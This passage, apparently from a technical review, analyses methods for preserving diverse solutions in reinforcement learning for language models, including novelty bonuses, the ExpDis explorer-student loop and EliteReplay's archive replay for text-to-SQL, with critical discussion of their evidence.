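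The headline gain is promising but uncertain. The run with the bonus solved 16 hard problems that the ordinary run missed, and missed nine that the ordinary run solved. If each of those 25 problems were equally likely to go either way, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. The 36% figure also comes from the checkpoint where the run with the bonus did best on mathematics. The result comes from only one base model and needs to be repeated.

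The proposed explanation is that ordinary reinforcement learning discourages useful habits. Maniparambil and colleagues used a classifier to label passages in the model's responses to the hard problems, and found that tentative ideas fell from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and abandoned approaches from 0.41 to 0.08. The bonus brought abandoned approaches back to their earlier level and tentative ideas to about 60% of theirs. But on the 16 problems that only the bonus run solved, the patterns of recovery they were looking for appeared in just 3 of the 24 successful responses, and in 8 of the 488 failures. These patterns may help, since they were more common among successes, but they can't account for most of the new solutions.

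The bonus also lowered accuracy on some of the training puzzles. Accuracy on Bridges was 79.5% in the ordinary run and 46.0% at the checkpoint that produced the mathematics result, although accuracy on another puzzle, Pattern, was 13 points higher. In small pilot runs, an ordinary entropy bonus performed as well as the novelty bonus but was less stable. Maniparambil and colleagues did not repeat that comparison at full scale, so it is unclear whether the novelty bonus is better than this simpler remedy.

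### Why most bonuses require a correct answer

Of these methods, only answer counting gives a bonus to wrong responses. The others don't, because a policy could keep earning the bonus by finding new ways to fail. Suppose one rollout in eight is correct, so GRPO gives each wrong response an advantage of −0.38. If ExTra also applied its bonus to wrong responses, one with a nearest similarity of 0.5 would get +0.5, raising its advantage to +0.12. The update would then make a wrong response more likely because it was unusual. Answer counting limits this problem because there are few distinct answers and the bonus shrinks each time an answer recurs.

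*Rebellious Student* (Kim, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) tested the correctness condition directly, using a related method called RLRT. RLRT gives a second copy of the model a correct solution as a hint and compares each token's probability with and without the hint. In correct rollouts, it gives extra credit to tokens that the hint makes less likely, because the policy departed from the hinted path and still succeeded. Applying the same weighting to wrong rollouts softened the penalty on such tokens. Responses kept getting longer, entropy kept rising, and training collapsed at around step 40.

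In the maze, it mattered that novelty search could keep a robot that had stopped 150 units from the goal and later build on it. A bonus restricted to correct answers gives no such credit to useful failures. A response with the right idea for a proof but a slip in the algebra earns no bonus, and Uniqueness-Aware RL penalizes it in full if its approach is unique in the group. When every rollout fails, none earns a bonus. These bonuses are therefore better suited to preserving solutions than to finding the first solution to a problem.

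They might still help indirectly with unsolved problems. Song and colleagues showed that a loss of variety spreads from solved problems to unsolved ones, and a gain could plausibly spread the same way. The mathematics results after puzzle training would fit that idea but don't establish it.

Dropping the correctness condition would not be enough to turn failures into stepping stones. Novelty search kept the failed robot's network, whereas a bonus only makes similar failures more likely. A new wrong answer also carries little information about progress. If the right answer is 20, a response that ends in 19 may be no closer to a valid solution than one that ends in 3.

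### Two less encouraging comparisons

Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, found no benefit from a novelty bonus. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions by searching a small set of paragraphs. The hardest questions needed two searches, with the second depending on the result of the first. Given 64 attempts at each of 100 such questions, the base model answered 77 correctly at least once, and the GRPO-trained model answered 81. A second run added 0.1 to the reward whenever a rollout retrieved a set of paragraphs that no other rollout in the batch had retrieved, even if its answer was wrong. That model solved 78. It solved four questions that the base model had missed and missed three that the base model had solved, compared with five and one for plain GRPO.

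This is weak evidence against novelty bonuses. A hardware conflict stopped the second run at step 700 of 1,000, and the plain run was also at 78 at step 850. Zhai and colleagues call the result indicative rather than definitive. The bonus also rewarded wrong answers, so the result is little evidence about bonuses that reward only correct ones.

The suggested explanation for the score is that plain GRPO had not narrowed the policy's searches, so a diversity bonus had no lost variety to restore. In 64 attempts at a question, the base model produced about 40 different sequences of searches, and the model trained with plain GRPO produced about 45. Measuring diversity under ordinary training first would show whether a task needs such a bonus.

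Kim and colleagues compared RLRT with DIVER, a method that rewards differences between whole responses. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base and drew 256 samples for each problem from AIME 2024 and AIME 2026. DIVER beat GRPO only narrowly, with the clearest gains at large k, while an entropy bonus stayed close to GRPO and sometimes fell below it. RLRT led at every k. Because DIVER competes with their own method, Kim and colleagues may not have tuned it as well as its developers would. A narrow margin on AIME can also reflect a difference of only one or two problems. Still, DIVER's narrow lead over GRPO fits the small leads that Uniqueness-Aware RL had over its stronger competitors.

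With the same base model, RLRT raised pass@1 on AIME 2024 from GRPO's 19.8% to 27.9%, and pass@16 from 40.0% to 63.3%. On Qwen3-8B, which had already been through extensive further training, pass@1 rose only from 70.2% to 70.6%. RLRT changes how much credit each token gets within a correct response, without checking whether two solutions differ, whereas DIVER and the four bonuses above score the response as a whole. Novelty bonuses may therefore be weak partly because they reward thousands of routine tokens along with the few that made a solution unusual.

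## Exploring with one model and training another

The novelty bonuses described so far all change the model that people will eventually use. Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, argue that the bonus should not be applied to that model. Their method, Exploration-Distillation (ExpDis), gives the bonus to a temporary model called the *explorer*. A second model, the *student*, learns from the explorer's correct solutions without the bonus. Go-Explore similarly finds solutions in one phase and trains a policy on them in another.

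They argue that a mathematics verifier scores only final answers, but training on its reward changes parameters that also store what the model knows about history and chemistry. A model could lose most of that knowledge and still earn full reward, so nothing in later training would push it to recover what it lost. A novelty bonus adds to the risk because it pushes the model away from familiar responses, and many of the new ones will be worse.

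### One round of the loop

The explorer starts as a copy of the base model and trains with DAPO, a variant of GRPO. Its reward for a response is

$$r = c + \lambda\, n \cdot \mathbb{1}[\text{correct}] + \ell$$

where $c$ is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, $n$ is the novelty score, $\lambda$ sets the strength of the bonus, and $\ell$ is a penalty of up to 1 for responses that approach the length limit. Only correct responses earn the bonus, because giving it to every response made training unstable.

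A filter then removes any response that has a wrong answer, runs past a token limit or gets stuck repeating itself. It keeps only the shortest remaining response for each problem, and at most 500 responses per round. Suppose the explorer solves a quadratic equation in 400 tokens with the formula and in 600 tokens by factoring. The filter drops the factoring solution, even if the explorer found it only because of the bonus.

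The student also starts from the base model. It first does two passes of supervised training on the filtered responses, then trains with DAPO without a bonus. In the next round, the new explorer and new student both start from this student. Several explorers can also run in parallel and pool their responses. Over four rounds, Punjwani and Goldblum lower $\lambda$ from 0.75 to 0.25.

Each method gets 300 reinforcement learning updates. ExpDis uses 200 for explorers and 100 for students, in addition to the short supervised stages. With four rounds and three explorers per round, each explorer gets only 16 or 17 updates before the loop discards it.

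### Random network distillation

The novelty score comes from *random network distillation* (RND), which Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) introduced for video games in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*. RND uses two small neural networks. The *target* has random parameters that never change, so it turns each input into an arbitrary but fixed list of numbers. The *predictor* is trained to match the target's output on inputs the agent has already encountered. Its error is low on similar inputs and high on unfamiliar ones, so the error is used as the novelty score.

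For example, suppose the networks output two numbers and the target gives (0.8, −0.3) for some response. If the predictor gives (0.7, −0.3), the root-mean-square error is 0.07. If it gives (0.2, 0.5), the error is 0.71, and the response earns a bonus ten times as large.

Burda and colleagues tested the idea on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor on many zeros and a varying number of examples of another digit. The predictor's error on new images of that digit fell as the number of training examples of it increased.

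Earlier methods rewarded an agent for errors in predicting what would happen next. The agent can then get stuck in front of anything random, such as a television showing static, because randomness never becomes predictable. RND avoids this because the target's output for a given input is fixed. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent with the older kind of bonus ended up moving back and forth between two rooms and scored 400. PPO scored 2,497 without a bonus and 8,152 with RND. On Pitfall, RND found no points. Burda and colleagues concluded that RND handles short-term choices but not plans that require giving up an early reward, such as saving keys for doors much later in the game.

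In ExpDis, the two networks take as input the language model's hidden states, the internal numbers it computes while processing text. Punjwani and Goldblum take these from three depths in the model and average them over the response. The predictor's parameters act as a rough memory of what the explorer has written, although nobody can recover a solution from them. This memory is short because both networks start afresh for every explorer and every round. The predictor also takes only one training step per policy update, so an explorer with 17 updates has a predictor with about 17 steps of training. Some of the explorer's bonus may therefore reflect arbitrary differences between two random networks rather than real novelty.

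### The results, and two rows that need explaining

The table gives pass@1 and pass@64, in percent, averaged over three years of AIME problems and two other mathematics benchmarks. All three models had been through further training before these experiments.

| Training | Qwen3-1.7B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Qwen3-4B, pass@1 / pass@64 | Ministral-3-3B, pass@1 / pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 43.4 / 73.8 | 61.1 / 79.9 | 28.0 / 56.5 |
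| DAPO | 45.6 / 74.6 | 62.6 / 81.1 | 29.6 / 60.1 |
| DAPO with the bonus | 45.1 / 74.4 | 62.2 / 80.8 | 29.2 / 59.2 |
| DAPO, four times the steps | 47.3 / 76.2 | 63.6 / 82.8 | 30.9 / 62.4 |
| ExpDis, one round | 48.9 / 77.8 | 64.7 / 84.5 | 32.2 / 64.6 |
| ExpDis, full method | 51.8 / 83.0 | 66.5 / 87.6 | 34.8 / 72.6 |

On Qwen3-1.7B, the full method beat DAPO by 6.2 points on pass@1 and 8.4 on pass@64. It also led on both measures for the other two models.

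However, two rows are too regular to take at face value. In the row for DAPO with the bonus, every score equals the base model's score plus three-quarters of DAPO's improvement. On Qwen3-1.7B, DAPO raised pass@1 from 43.42% to 45.63%, and 43.42 + 0.75 × 2.21 is 45.08, which is the published score. In the row for four times the steps, every score is the midpoint between DAPO and one round of ExpDis. For the same model, the midpoint of 45.63 and 48.93 is 47.28, which is also the published score.

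Punjwani and Goldblum report seven values of k for each of the three models, and both patterns hold for all 21 scores in each row, to within 0.01 points. Separate training runs would not produce this by chance. The paper presents both rows as training runs, but the scores look as if they were calculated from other rows. Until this is explained, neither row is good evidence. A midpoint always lies below the higher of its two endpoints, so the second row can't be used to tell whether longer training would catch up with ExpDis.

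The other rows don't follow either pattern. Punjwani and Goldblum also tried the direct bonus at weights from 0.25 to 2, with three random seeds, and report that it lowered average accuracy compared with plain DAPO. This sweep is better evidence about the direct bonus, although the task may not have suited a bonus. Plain DAPO raised pass@64 on all three models, so a bonus had no lost coverage to restore at 64 attempts.

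### Does a direct bonus have to hurt?

Part of the problem may be that ExpDis adds its bonus to the reward before comparing rollouts, so a correct response can end up below average. Suppose seven of eight rollouts are correct. Six earn a bonus of 0.4 and one familiar solution earns 0.02. The average reward is 1.05 and the familiar solution gets 1.02, so the update makes that correct solution less likely. This does little harm in a temporary explorer but is a real drawback in the model people will use. ExTra avoids this by adding the bonus after calculating the advantages.

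In *Navigate the Unknown*, Gao, Pan and colleagues (2026) do the same with an RND bonus and get better results. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on Countdown puzzles with four numbers. The bonus raised GRPO's accuracy from 38.7% to 47.4%, averaged over five runs, although scores within each method varied by about five points from run to run. With DAPO, accuracy rose from 46.9% to 49.2%. On an easier mix of puzzles, adding the bonus to the reward for every response raised GRPO's accuracy from 67.1% to 69.4%. Restricting the bonus to wrong responses raised accuracy to 70.7%, and adding it after computing the advantages raised accuracy to 71.3%.

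Gao and colleagues give the bonus only to wrong responses, while most other methods require a correct one. This gives the policy some signal when every rollout fails. They cap the bonus and shrink it as training goes on to limit the risk of rewarding new kinds of failure. A new wrong attempt may also be more useful in Countdown, which largely involves trying unfamiliar combinations, than in a long proof.

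*Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models* (Tuyls, Foster and colleagues, 2025) uses a different direct bonus, which is larger for responses whose hidden states differ from those of the other rollouts in the batch. On AIME 2024, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained with this bonus did as well with 80 attempts as the GRPO version did with 256, but its pass@k was slightly lower at small k.

These results suggest that a direct bonus doesn't have to lower accuracy on the trained task. But both papers tested their trained models only on mathematics and number puzzles, so they don't show whether the bonus damaged other abilities.

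### Damage outside mathematics

Punjwani and Goldblum tested for such damage on five benchmarks covering factual knowledge, logic puzzles and instruction following. The model trained using DAPO with the bonus scored below the base model on these benchmarks, although it had improved at mathematics. ExpDis avoided the decline. Punjwani and Goldblum call the drops modest and speculate that larger training runs could do more harm.

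Attributing the damage to the novelty bonus requires a comparison with ordinary RLVR, which has an equally narrow reward. *Beyond Reasoning Gains* (2025) found that training for reasoning could erode other abilities in models that take both images and text, so some damage can occur without a novelty bonus. However, *Beyond Forgetting* (2026) cites evidence that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting than supervised training when both reach the same performance on the new task. ExpDis adds a supervised stage, which might be expected to increase forgetting, but the small number of examples, all written by a model closely related to the student, may have limited it.

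The direct-bonus run also had no penalty for diverging from the base model. Such a penalty might protect general abilities without a second model, but it can lower accuracy. In Gao and colleagues' Countdown experiments, a penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 reduced GRPO's accuracy from 38.7% to 36.7%, and one of 0.01 reduced it to 17.8%.

ExpDis's filter also checks only the final answer, the length and any repetition, so a response can pass with poor reasoning that happens to reach the right number. Punjwani and Goldblum measured how well the reasoning supported the answer and found that the bonus usually weakened that support, though only mildly by the last round.

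### Which kinds of diversity the student keeps

Punjwani and Goldblum counted approaches using a model trained to judge whether two mathematical solutions take the same approach. They grouped each problem's responses by approach and divided the number of groups by the number of responses. On AIME 2024, this *semantic diversity* was 0.100 for the base version of Qwen3-1.7B, 0.096 after DAPO, 0.120 after one round of ExpDis and 0.143 after the full method. For 64 responses, that would mean about six approaches from the base model and nine after the full method. The measure includes wrong responses, so some of the extra approaches may not work.

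Averaged across the three models, the student's semantic diversity nearly caught up with the explorers' over four rounds. Its *lexical diversity*, the share of four-word sequences that are distinct, moved further from theirs while its accuracy kept rising. Lexical diversity therefore seems a poor target for exploration.

The increase in approaches is a little surprising because the filter keeps only one solution per problem, so the student never trains on two methods for the same problem. The student probably learns different methods from different problems and then tries them on a wider range of problems.

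### How much of the gain comes from novelty?

On Qwen3-1.7B, one round with one explorer improved pass@1 by 3.3 points over DAPO. Using three explorers instead of one added 0.5 points, and repeating the loop added about 2.3 more. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the novelty bonus. The obvious control would be to run the same loop with $\lambda = 0$, so that the explorer trains with ordinary DAPO. Punjwani and Goldblum tested weights from 0.25 upward but report no results for an explorer trained without the bonus.

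That control matters because a similar loop already existed. As they note, DeepSeek-R1's developers fine-tuned their base model on correct responses from an earlier reinforcement learning run and then ran reinforcement learning again, with no novelty bonus. Rath and colleagues also trained a model on its own shortest correct responses without a bonus, and its policy entropy rose. In *TREK*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) use distillation to widen exploration on hard prompts before reinforcement learning. Distillation could therefore supply much of the variety attributed to the explorers in ExpDis.

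The best indirect evidence comes from changing the novelty measure. In a single round, ExpDis reached an average pass@1 of 48.9% with RND, 48.1% with a bonus adapted from Tuyls and colleagues, and 47.4% with one based on distance to the nearest earlier solutions. All three versions beat DAPO, which scored 45.6%. This could mean that any reasonable novelty bonus helps, or that most of the gain comes from the loop, whichever bonus is used. The differences among the three versions suggest that the choice of bonus matters somewhat, but they could also be random variation between runs.

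Experiments that remove one stage at a time show that the loop needs both filtering and further reinforcement learning. On AIME 2024, DAPO scored 50.1%. Unfiltered distillation followed by reinforcement learning scored 49.8%, as did filtered distillation without later reinforcement learning. Using both raised the score to 52.8%. The test has 30 problems, so the 2.7-point lead over DAPO is less than one more problem solved per run, on average.

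The student's reinforcement learning also used a learning rate one-fifth as large as DAPO's, and smaller steps late in training might help by themselves. A DAPO run with the same reduction for its last 100 updates would test this.

So novelty could explain none, some or all of the first round's 3.3-point gain. Distillation and repetition probably account for a good part of the total gain, since both could plausibly produce gains on their own and each explorer had so little time in the later rounds to learn what was new.

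### Exploring without a second set of parameters

A single model can also keep exploration separate from the final policy. *R²PO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second output layer to the policy, samples varied training rollouts from it, and removes it after training. *Instruction-Conditioned Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Self-Distillation to an Unconditioned Policy* (Dilkes, Yazdanpanah and Stein, 2026) varies the prompt instead. For each problem, five of eight rollouts get an extra instruction, such as one to look for symmetry. The model learns from these rollouts by reinforcement learning, and a second term in the training objective teaches it to produce the correct ones without the instruction.

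Experiments with Qwen3-1.7B separate the effect of varied exploration from that of distillation. Over five seeds, average pass@1 was 24.4% for DAPO, 24.8% with instructions alone and 25.6% with both instructions and distillation (the full method). The full method's lead over DAPO was fairly reliable, with a 95% interval of 0.6 to 1.6 points. The extra gain from distillation was less certain, with an interval of −0.3 to 1.6 points. On Qwen3-4B, the full method scored 34.5%, below DAPO's 36.1%. Both methods reduced the smaller model's coverage, with pass@256 falling from 51.2% for the base model to 48.3% after DAPO and 47.5% after the full method.

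Dilkes and colleagues also show that such gains can shrink quickly as seeds are added. Instructions alone appeared to beat DAPO by 2.9 points with one seed, but by only 1.3 with three and 0.5 with five. ExpDis's one-round lead of 3.3 points on the same base model could shrink too, and the published scores for its main comparison don't include the spread across seeds. To test directly whether separate parameters help, researchers could train one model with the bonus for 200 updates and then without it for 100, and compare it with an explorer and student given the same schedule.

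ExpDis is therefore better evidence for separating exploration from training than for QD search. It has no grid of behavior descriptors and keeps no elites. Its filter selects by length within each problem, so it keeps the shorter of two good solutions even when they use different methods. A QD version could keep the shortest correct solution for each strategy and train the student on all of them.

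## EliteReplay, which replays an archive of diverse solutions

*EliteReplay* (Moussa, Lee and Kumar, 2026) keeps the shortest correct solution for each strategy, whereas ExpDis keeps only one per problem. EliteReplay runs a version of MAP-Elites on the base model before reinforcement learning starts, then trains the policy to imitate some of the archived solutions at every step.

The task is text-to-SQL. SQL is the standard language for querying databases. The model gets a question and a description of the tables, and must write a query that finds the answer. The verifier runs this query and a human-written reference query on the same database and checks whether the results match.

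One test question is to find the names of a high-school student's friends, given that the student is called Kyle. A query can look up Kyle's ID, then the friends' IDs, then their names, with each lookup nested inside the next. Another query can join the table of students to the table of friendships and filter the combined rows. Both return the same names, but a program can tell the two queries apart by their structure, which is much harder to do with two mathematical proofs.

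### Filling the archive

Moussa and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B-Base on 5,000 questions from BIRD, a text-to-SQL benchmark, and built the archive from 1,000 of them, with a separate small archive for each question. The frozen base model first writes eight queries per question, and only the correct ones can enter its archive.

A larger model, the labeler, then reads up to 1,000 of these correct queries and lists 24 approaches, such as "existence check" and "sort and limit". Each cell combines one of these approaches with features that a program extracts from the query, including its use of joins, subqueries and aggregation (such as counts and averages). A cell holds at most one query, and a shorter correct query replaces a longer one.

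The search then runs for eight rounds, with eight attempts per question in each. The labeler suggests approaches that might work, and the algorithm picks one that the question's archive doesn't yet contain, favoring those it has tried least. The base model writes a new query from the question, this target approach and an existing elite. This lets the search aim at a particular kind of cell, which ordinary MAP-Elites can't do. The new query may not use the target approach, so the algorithm files it under the approach it actually uses.

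Suppose the archive for the question about Kyle holds one nested query of 40 tokens, and the algorithm prompts the model to write a join. A correct join fills a new cell. If the model instead writes another nested query with the same features, the new query replaces the elite if it is 35 tokens long, but the algorithm discards it if it is 45 tokens long.

The search generated 72,000 candidates, of which 38,139 were correct. The number of filled cells rose from 1,132 after the initial samples to 2,125 after four rounds and 2,708 after eight. More sampling would have filled some of those cells anyway, so Moussa and colleagues also built a control archive from 72,000 ordinary attempts by the base model on the same questions. Across the 547 questions with at least two solutions in each archive, pairs of solutions used different strategies 66.2% of the time in the QD archive and 45.5% in the control.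 For training, they took 1,500 solutions from each archive. The QD set covers 780 questions, with just under two solutions per question.

### Adding replay to GRPO

During training, the policy minimizes a weighted sum of two losses:

$$L = 0.95\,L_{\text{GRPO}} + 0.05\,L_{\text{replay}}$$

For an archived solution of $T$ tokens, the replay loss is

$$-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t$$

where $p_t$ is the probability that the policy gives to token $t$. Averaging this over a batch of archived solutions gives $L_{\text{replay}}$, so replay is ordinary supervised training. If the policy gives every token of an archived query a probability of 0.9, that query contributes a loss of 0.11, and at 0.5 it contributes 0.69. Each step uses 1,024 fresh rollouts and 128 archived solutions, so over 100 steps the policy sees each archived solution about eight or nine times.

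Unlike GRPO, replay can reinforce a strategy that the policy no longer samples, and it pushes hardest on solutions that have become unlikely under the policy. Suppose the archive holds one solution for each strategy of the earlier toy policy, which uses strategy A 60% of the time, uses strategy B 30%, and fails 10%. With groups of eight rollouts, replay at this weight cancels about 23% of GRPO's push toward A over B. Once the policy succeeds 98% of the time, replay cancels all of that push, because all eight rollouts succeed in 85% of groups and those groups give GRPO no signal, while replay continues at full strength. Real training differs from this example because most of the 5,000 questions have no archived solutions and can benefit from replay only through shared parameters.

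EliteReplay's mixed loss comes from *On-Policy RL Meets Off-Policy Experts* (2025), where a fixed weight worked less well. Zhang, Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on solutions written by DeepSeek-R1, which averaged 6,132 tokens on mathematics problems, compared with 659 for Qwen's own. Every fixed weight did worse than one that shrank during training, and a weight of 0.02 gave no significant improvement over reinforcement learning alone. A fixed weight probably works for EliteReplay because the base model wrote the archive, so the policy does not have to learn another model's style. Raising EliteReplay's weight from 0.02 to 0.15 lowered pass@1 on BIRD from 53.4% to 50.3%, while pass@128 stayed between 73.1% and 74.8%.

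### Counting strategies instead of successes

Because pass@k cannot register a lost strategy, Moussa and colleagues also report *U@k*, the expected number of distinct correct strategies in $k$ samples. The counting argument behind pass@k works here too, applied to one strategy at a time:

$$U@k = \sum_{s}\left[1 - \frac{\binom{n-c_s}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of samples drawn and $c_s$ is the number of correct samples that use strategy $s$. Suppose a model writes four correct queries, three with one strategy and one with another. Any two of them include a success, so pass@2 is 1. Of the six possible pairs, three contain one strategy and three contain both, so U@2 is 1.5.

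A program identifies the strategy from the query's structure, ignoring details such as the names given to tables. The metric doesn't use the labels that guided the search, but it overlaps with them because both take account of joins, subqueries and aggregation. Structural differences can also be trivial. For a question about professionals who have never treated a dog, two of the listed strategies differ only by an unnecessary join.

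*Strategy retention* is the share of the base model's correct strategies that the trained model still produces. If the base model used three correct strategies on a question and the trained model uses two of them plus a new one, retention is two-thirds, because new strategies don't count. A strategy that the base model used once in 128 samples counts as much as one it used a hundred times. Moussa and colleagues average retention over the 825 BIRD questions and 562 Spider questions for which the base model found at least two strategies.

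Even an unchanged model would score below 100%, because a strategy with a 1-in-128 chance of appearing in each sample is absent from a second set of 128 samples 37% of the time. Sampling the base model twice would show how much of the measured loss is due to chance in sampling.

### Results against four other methods

Moussa and colleagues compared EliteReplay with plain GRPO and three methods that could preserve coverage, all trained on the same BIRD questions for 100 steps.

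MaxRL, from *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026), divides each advantage by the group's mean reward instead of its standard deviation. If one rollout in eight is correct, it gets +7 and the others get −1, compared with +2.65 and −0.38 under GRPO. If seven are correct, each correct rollout gets +0.14. In expectation, this approximates maximizing the logarithm of the success rate, which puts much more weight on hard questions. However, all correct rollouts for a question still get equal credit.

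*SetPO* (2026) rewards each rollout for how much it adds to the diversity of its group, measured with embeddings.

*The Choice of Divergence* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) introduces DPH-F, the closest method to EliteReplay. The usual penalty for moving away from the base model is computed on the policy's samples, so it misses strategies that the policy has stopped sampling. DPH-F instead uses responses sampled from the base model and penalizes the policy for making them unlikely. In its ideal form, this penalty gives the same gradient as supervised training on those responses, so DPH-F is also a kind of replay.

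The base model solved 73.7% of BIRD's 1,534 development questions within 128 samples (pass@128), compared with 67.9% for GRPO and 74.8% for EliteReplay, so EliteReplay roughly preserved the base model's coverage. EliteReplay also had the highest pass@128 of the five trained models on Spider, a second SQL benchmark that none of them had trained on, and it produced up to 77% more distinct correct strategies than the strongest competing method.

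The table covers some of the strategies on Spider. Its column headings give the percentage of questions on which the base model used each strategy successfully, and the rows give the change in percentage points.

| Training | Subquery filter with one overall total (21%) | Join (17%) | Subquery filter alone (12%) | Less common strategies (44%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | −16 | −7 | −12 | −25 |
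| SetPO | −16 | −6 | −11 | −21 |
| DPH-F | −15 | −7 | −8 | −23 |
| MaxRL | −14 | −8 | −9 | −22 |
| EliteReplay | −8 | −1 | −4 | −12 |

The three other diversity-preserving methods did only slightly better than GRPO. EliteReplay roughly halved the losses in the first and last columns and did even better on joins, but it also lost more than a quarter of the base model's coverage with less common strategies.

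Moussa and colleagues tested EliteReplay on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, to check for effects outside SQL. They conclude that it raises accuracy both within and outside its training distribution. This check matters because training on SQL can weaken a model's mathematics. In Li and colleagues' experiments, SQL training with GRPO lowered Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's average pass@k over six mathematics benchmarks from 60.4% to 52.4%. With DPH-F the average was 61.0%, apparently because rehearsing the base model's SQL responses was enough to protect its mathematics.

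### Questions with two right answers

Having several strategies matters most to a user when a question is ambiguous. *Benchmarking and Improving Text-to-SQL Generation under Ambiguity* (2023) introduced AmbiQT, a benchmark of more than 3,000 questions, each with two valid SQL queries. For example, one question asks for the average earnings of all poker players, and the database contains both individual earnings and a column of precomputed averages. A model that always picks the same column can miss what the user meant, even if it reliably writes valid queries.

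Moussa and colleagues drew 128 samples for each of 500 AmbiQT questions and counted the questions for which a model produced correct queries for both readings. GRPO did so on 4.2% of questions, the best competing method on 14.2%, EliteReplay on 27.0% and the base model on 37.0%. EliteReplay closed a little over half of the gap between the best competing method and the base model.

This result is good evidence that EliteReplay kept alternatives available, but a usable product would need to produce them in far fewer than 128 attempts. Few users would want to sort through that many queries, and with eight samples the base model covered both readings only 10.3% of the time.

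### Does the gain come from replay or from the search?

EliteReplay differs from GRPO in two ways, since it replays solutions and it uses QD search to choose them. Moussa and colleagues separated the two by replaying the control archive of ordinary base-model samples with the same loss, weight and number of examples. They also tried supervised training on the QD archive first, followed by GRPO without replay. These are the results on BIRD:

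| Training | Pass@128 (%) | U@128 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 67.9 | 3.0 |
| QD archive first, then GRPO | 68.5 | 3.0 |
| GRPO with replay of ordinary samples | 75.6 | 7.4 |
| GRPO with replay of the QD archive (EliteReplay) | 74.8 | 9.1 |

Of the 6.1 strategies that EliteReplay adds to GRPO's total, 4.4 come from replaying ordinary samples and 1.7 from QD search. Replaying ordinary samples scored slightly higher than EliteReplay on pass@128, but the difference was about 12 of 1,534 questions and could easily be chance. Anyone who only wants to keep problems solvable could skip the search.

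The extra strategies do seem to come from the archive. Higher accuracy is unlikely to explain them, since pass@1 was almost the same for EliteReplay (52.5%) and ordinary replay (51.7%). EliteReplay also produced more strategies at 16 samples, 3.0 against 2.4. Ordinary samples mostly repeat the base model's most common approaches, so replaying them helps the rare ones less.

It's less clear that MAP-Elites itself was responsible. During the search, a 30-billion-parameter labeler suggested approaches that the 4-billion-parameter base model might never have tried unprompted, while the control archive had no such suggestions. Asking the base model to try each suggested approach in turn, with no elites or parent solutions, might have produced much the same archive.

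The base model wrote many of the archived queries only after a prompt named the approach, but replay pairs each query with the original question alone. Besides preserving solutions, EliteReplay therefore trains the policy to produce some that the base model might rarely have sampled from the question alone.

Li and colleagues' results also suggest that replay is the most important part of the method. In one experiment, they skipped QD search and applied a related penalty to all 8,958 training questions, using one base-model response for each. Pass@16 on BIRD was 76.6%, compared with 67.7% for GRPO and 75.0% for the base model. Accuracy with the single most likely response was 57.4%, slightly below GRPO's 58.5%.

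The DPH-F comparison in *EliteReplay* is less impressive because part of EliteReplay's lead may come from having more and better solutions to replay. Moussa and colleagues applied DPH-F only to questions that the base model got right in all eight attempts, and kept one response for each, 301 in total. Li and colleagues used the same threshold in one of their versions but kept all eight responses per question. EliteReplay had 1,500 archived solutions, many of them presumably for harder questions.

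### Why the replay has to continue

Supervised training on the QD archive before GRPO gave the policy the same solutions that EliteReplay replays, but U@128 still ended at 3.0. GRPO evidently erased the added variety within 100 steps. This schedule had a higher pass@1 than EliteReplay, 56.9% against 52.5%, so keeping the strategies lowers accuracy.

ExpDis trains its student in the same order, and that student ended up with more approaches. But each student got only about 25 reinforcement learning updates per round, at a low learning rate, which may not have been enough training for it to lose those approaches.

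A reasonable objection to replay, raised in *DyJR* (2026), is that directly maximizing the likelihood of past rollouts makes a policy overfit particular solution paths and explore less. Supervised training on the control archive, without reinforcement learning, seems to have had this effect. It gave a pass@128 of about 66% on BIRD, compared with 73.7% for the base model and 74.6% for training on the QD archive. *What pass@k Cannot Measure* similarly reports that training a model on its own shortest correct responses significantly reduced its coverage of hard problems.

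However, the same ordinary samples raised pass@128 to 75.6% when mixed into GRPO at a weight of 0.05. Replay at that weight may be strong enough to keep strategies from disappearing but too weak to restrict the policy to the narrow set in the samples. The source of the solutions probably matters too. *DyJR* addresses rollouts from earlier in training, which reflect what the policy already favored, whereas EliteReplay collects its solutions before reinforcement learning has narrowed the policy. Even a buffer of recent rollouts is not necessarily harmful, since *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* reports that a well-designed one can preserve policy entropy.

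### How far the result reaches

Some of the strategies that EliteReplay preserves may be correct only by luck. For example, one accepted strategy for a Spider question about the three highest-rated television series first removes every series with a below-average rating, which works only if at least three series remain. *SpotIt* (2025) addresses this weakness by searching for another database on which a query and the reference query return different results. This check would show how many of the nine strategies are valid in general.

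The reference queries also have problems. In *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found errors in 52.8% of the examples in an official subset of BIRD's development questions. When they corrected 100 development examples and retested 16 systems, one system rose from seventh place to first. EliteReplay's lead over GRPO in strategies is probably too large for such errors to explain, but the 0.8-point difference in pass@128 between the two kinds of replay is very little evidence that either is better.

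All the training runs used the same 4-billion-parameter model and SQL dataset, and each lasted 100 steps. Longer training might make the rarer strategies less common despite replay, or might make replay more valuable as GRPO further narrows the range of strategies the model uses. The search also takes considerable compute. It generated 72,000 candidates, compared with 102,400 rollouts in all of GRPO training, and the labeler required additional compute.

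The archive also stays fixed once training begins, so it never gains solutions to questions the base model never solved or strategies the policy discovers during training. MAP-Elites normally keeps inserting solutions throughout the search. EliteReplay could do the same with the policy's own rollouts, which the verifier already checks, though it would also need to assign each correct one to a cell.

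## Training several models to differ

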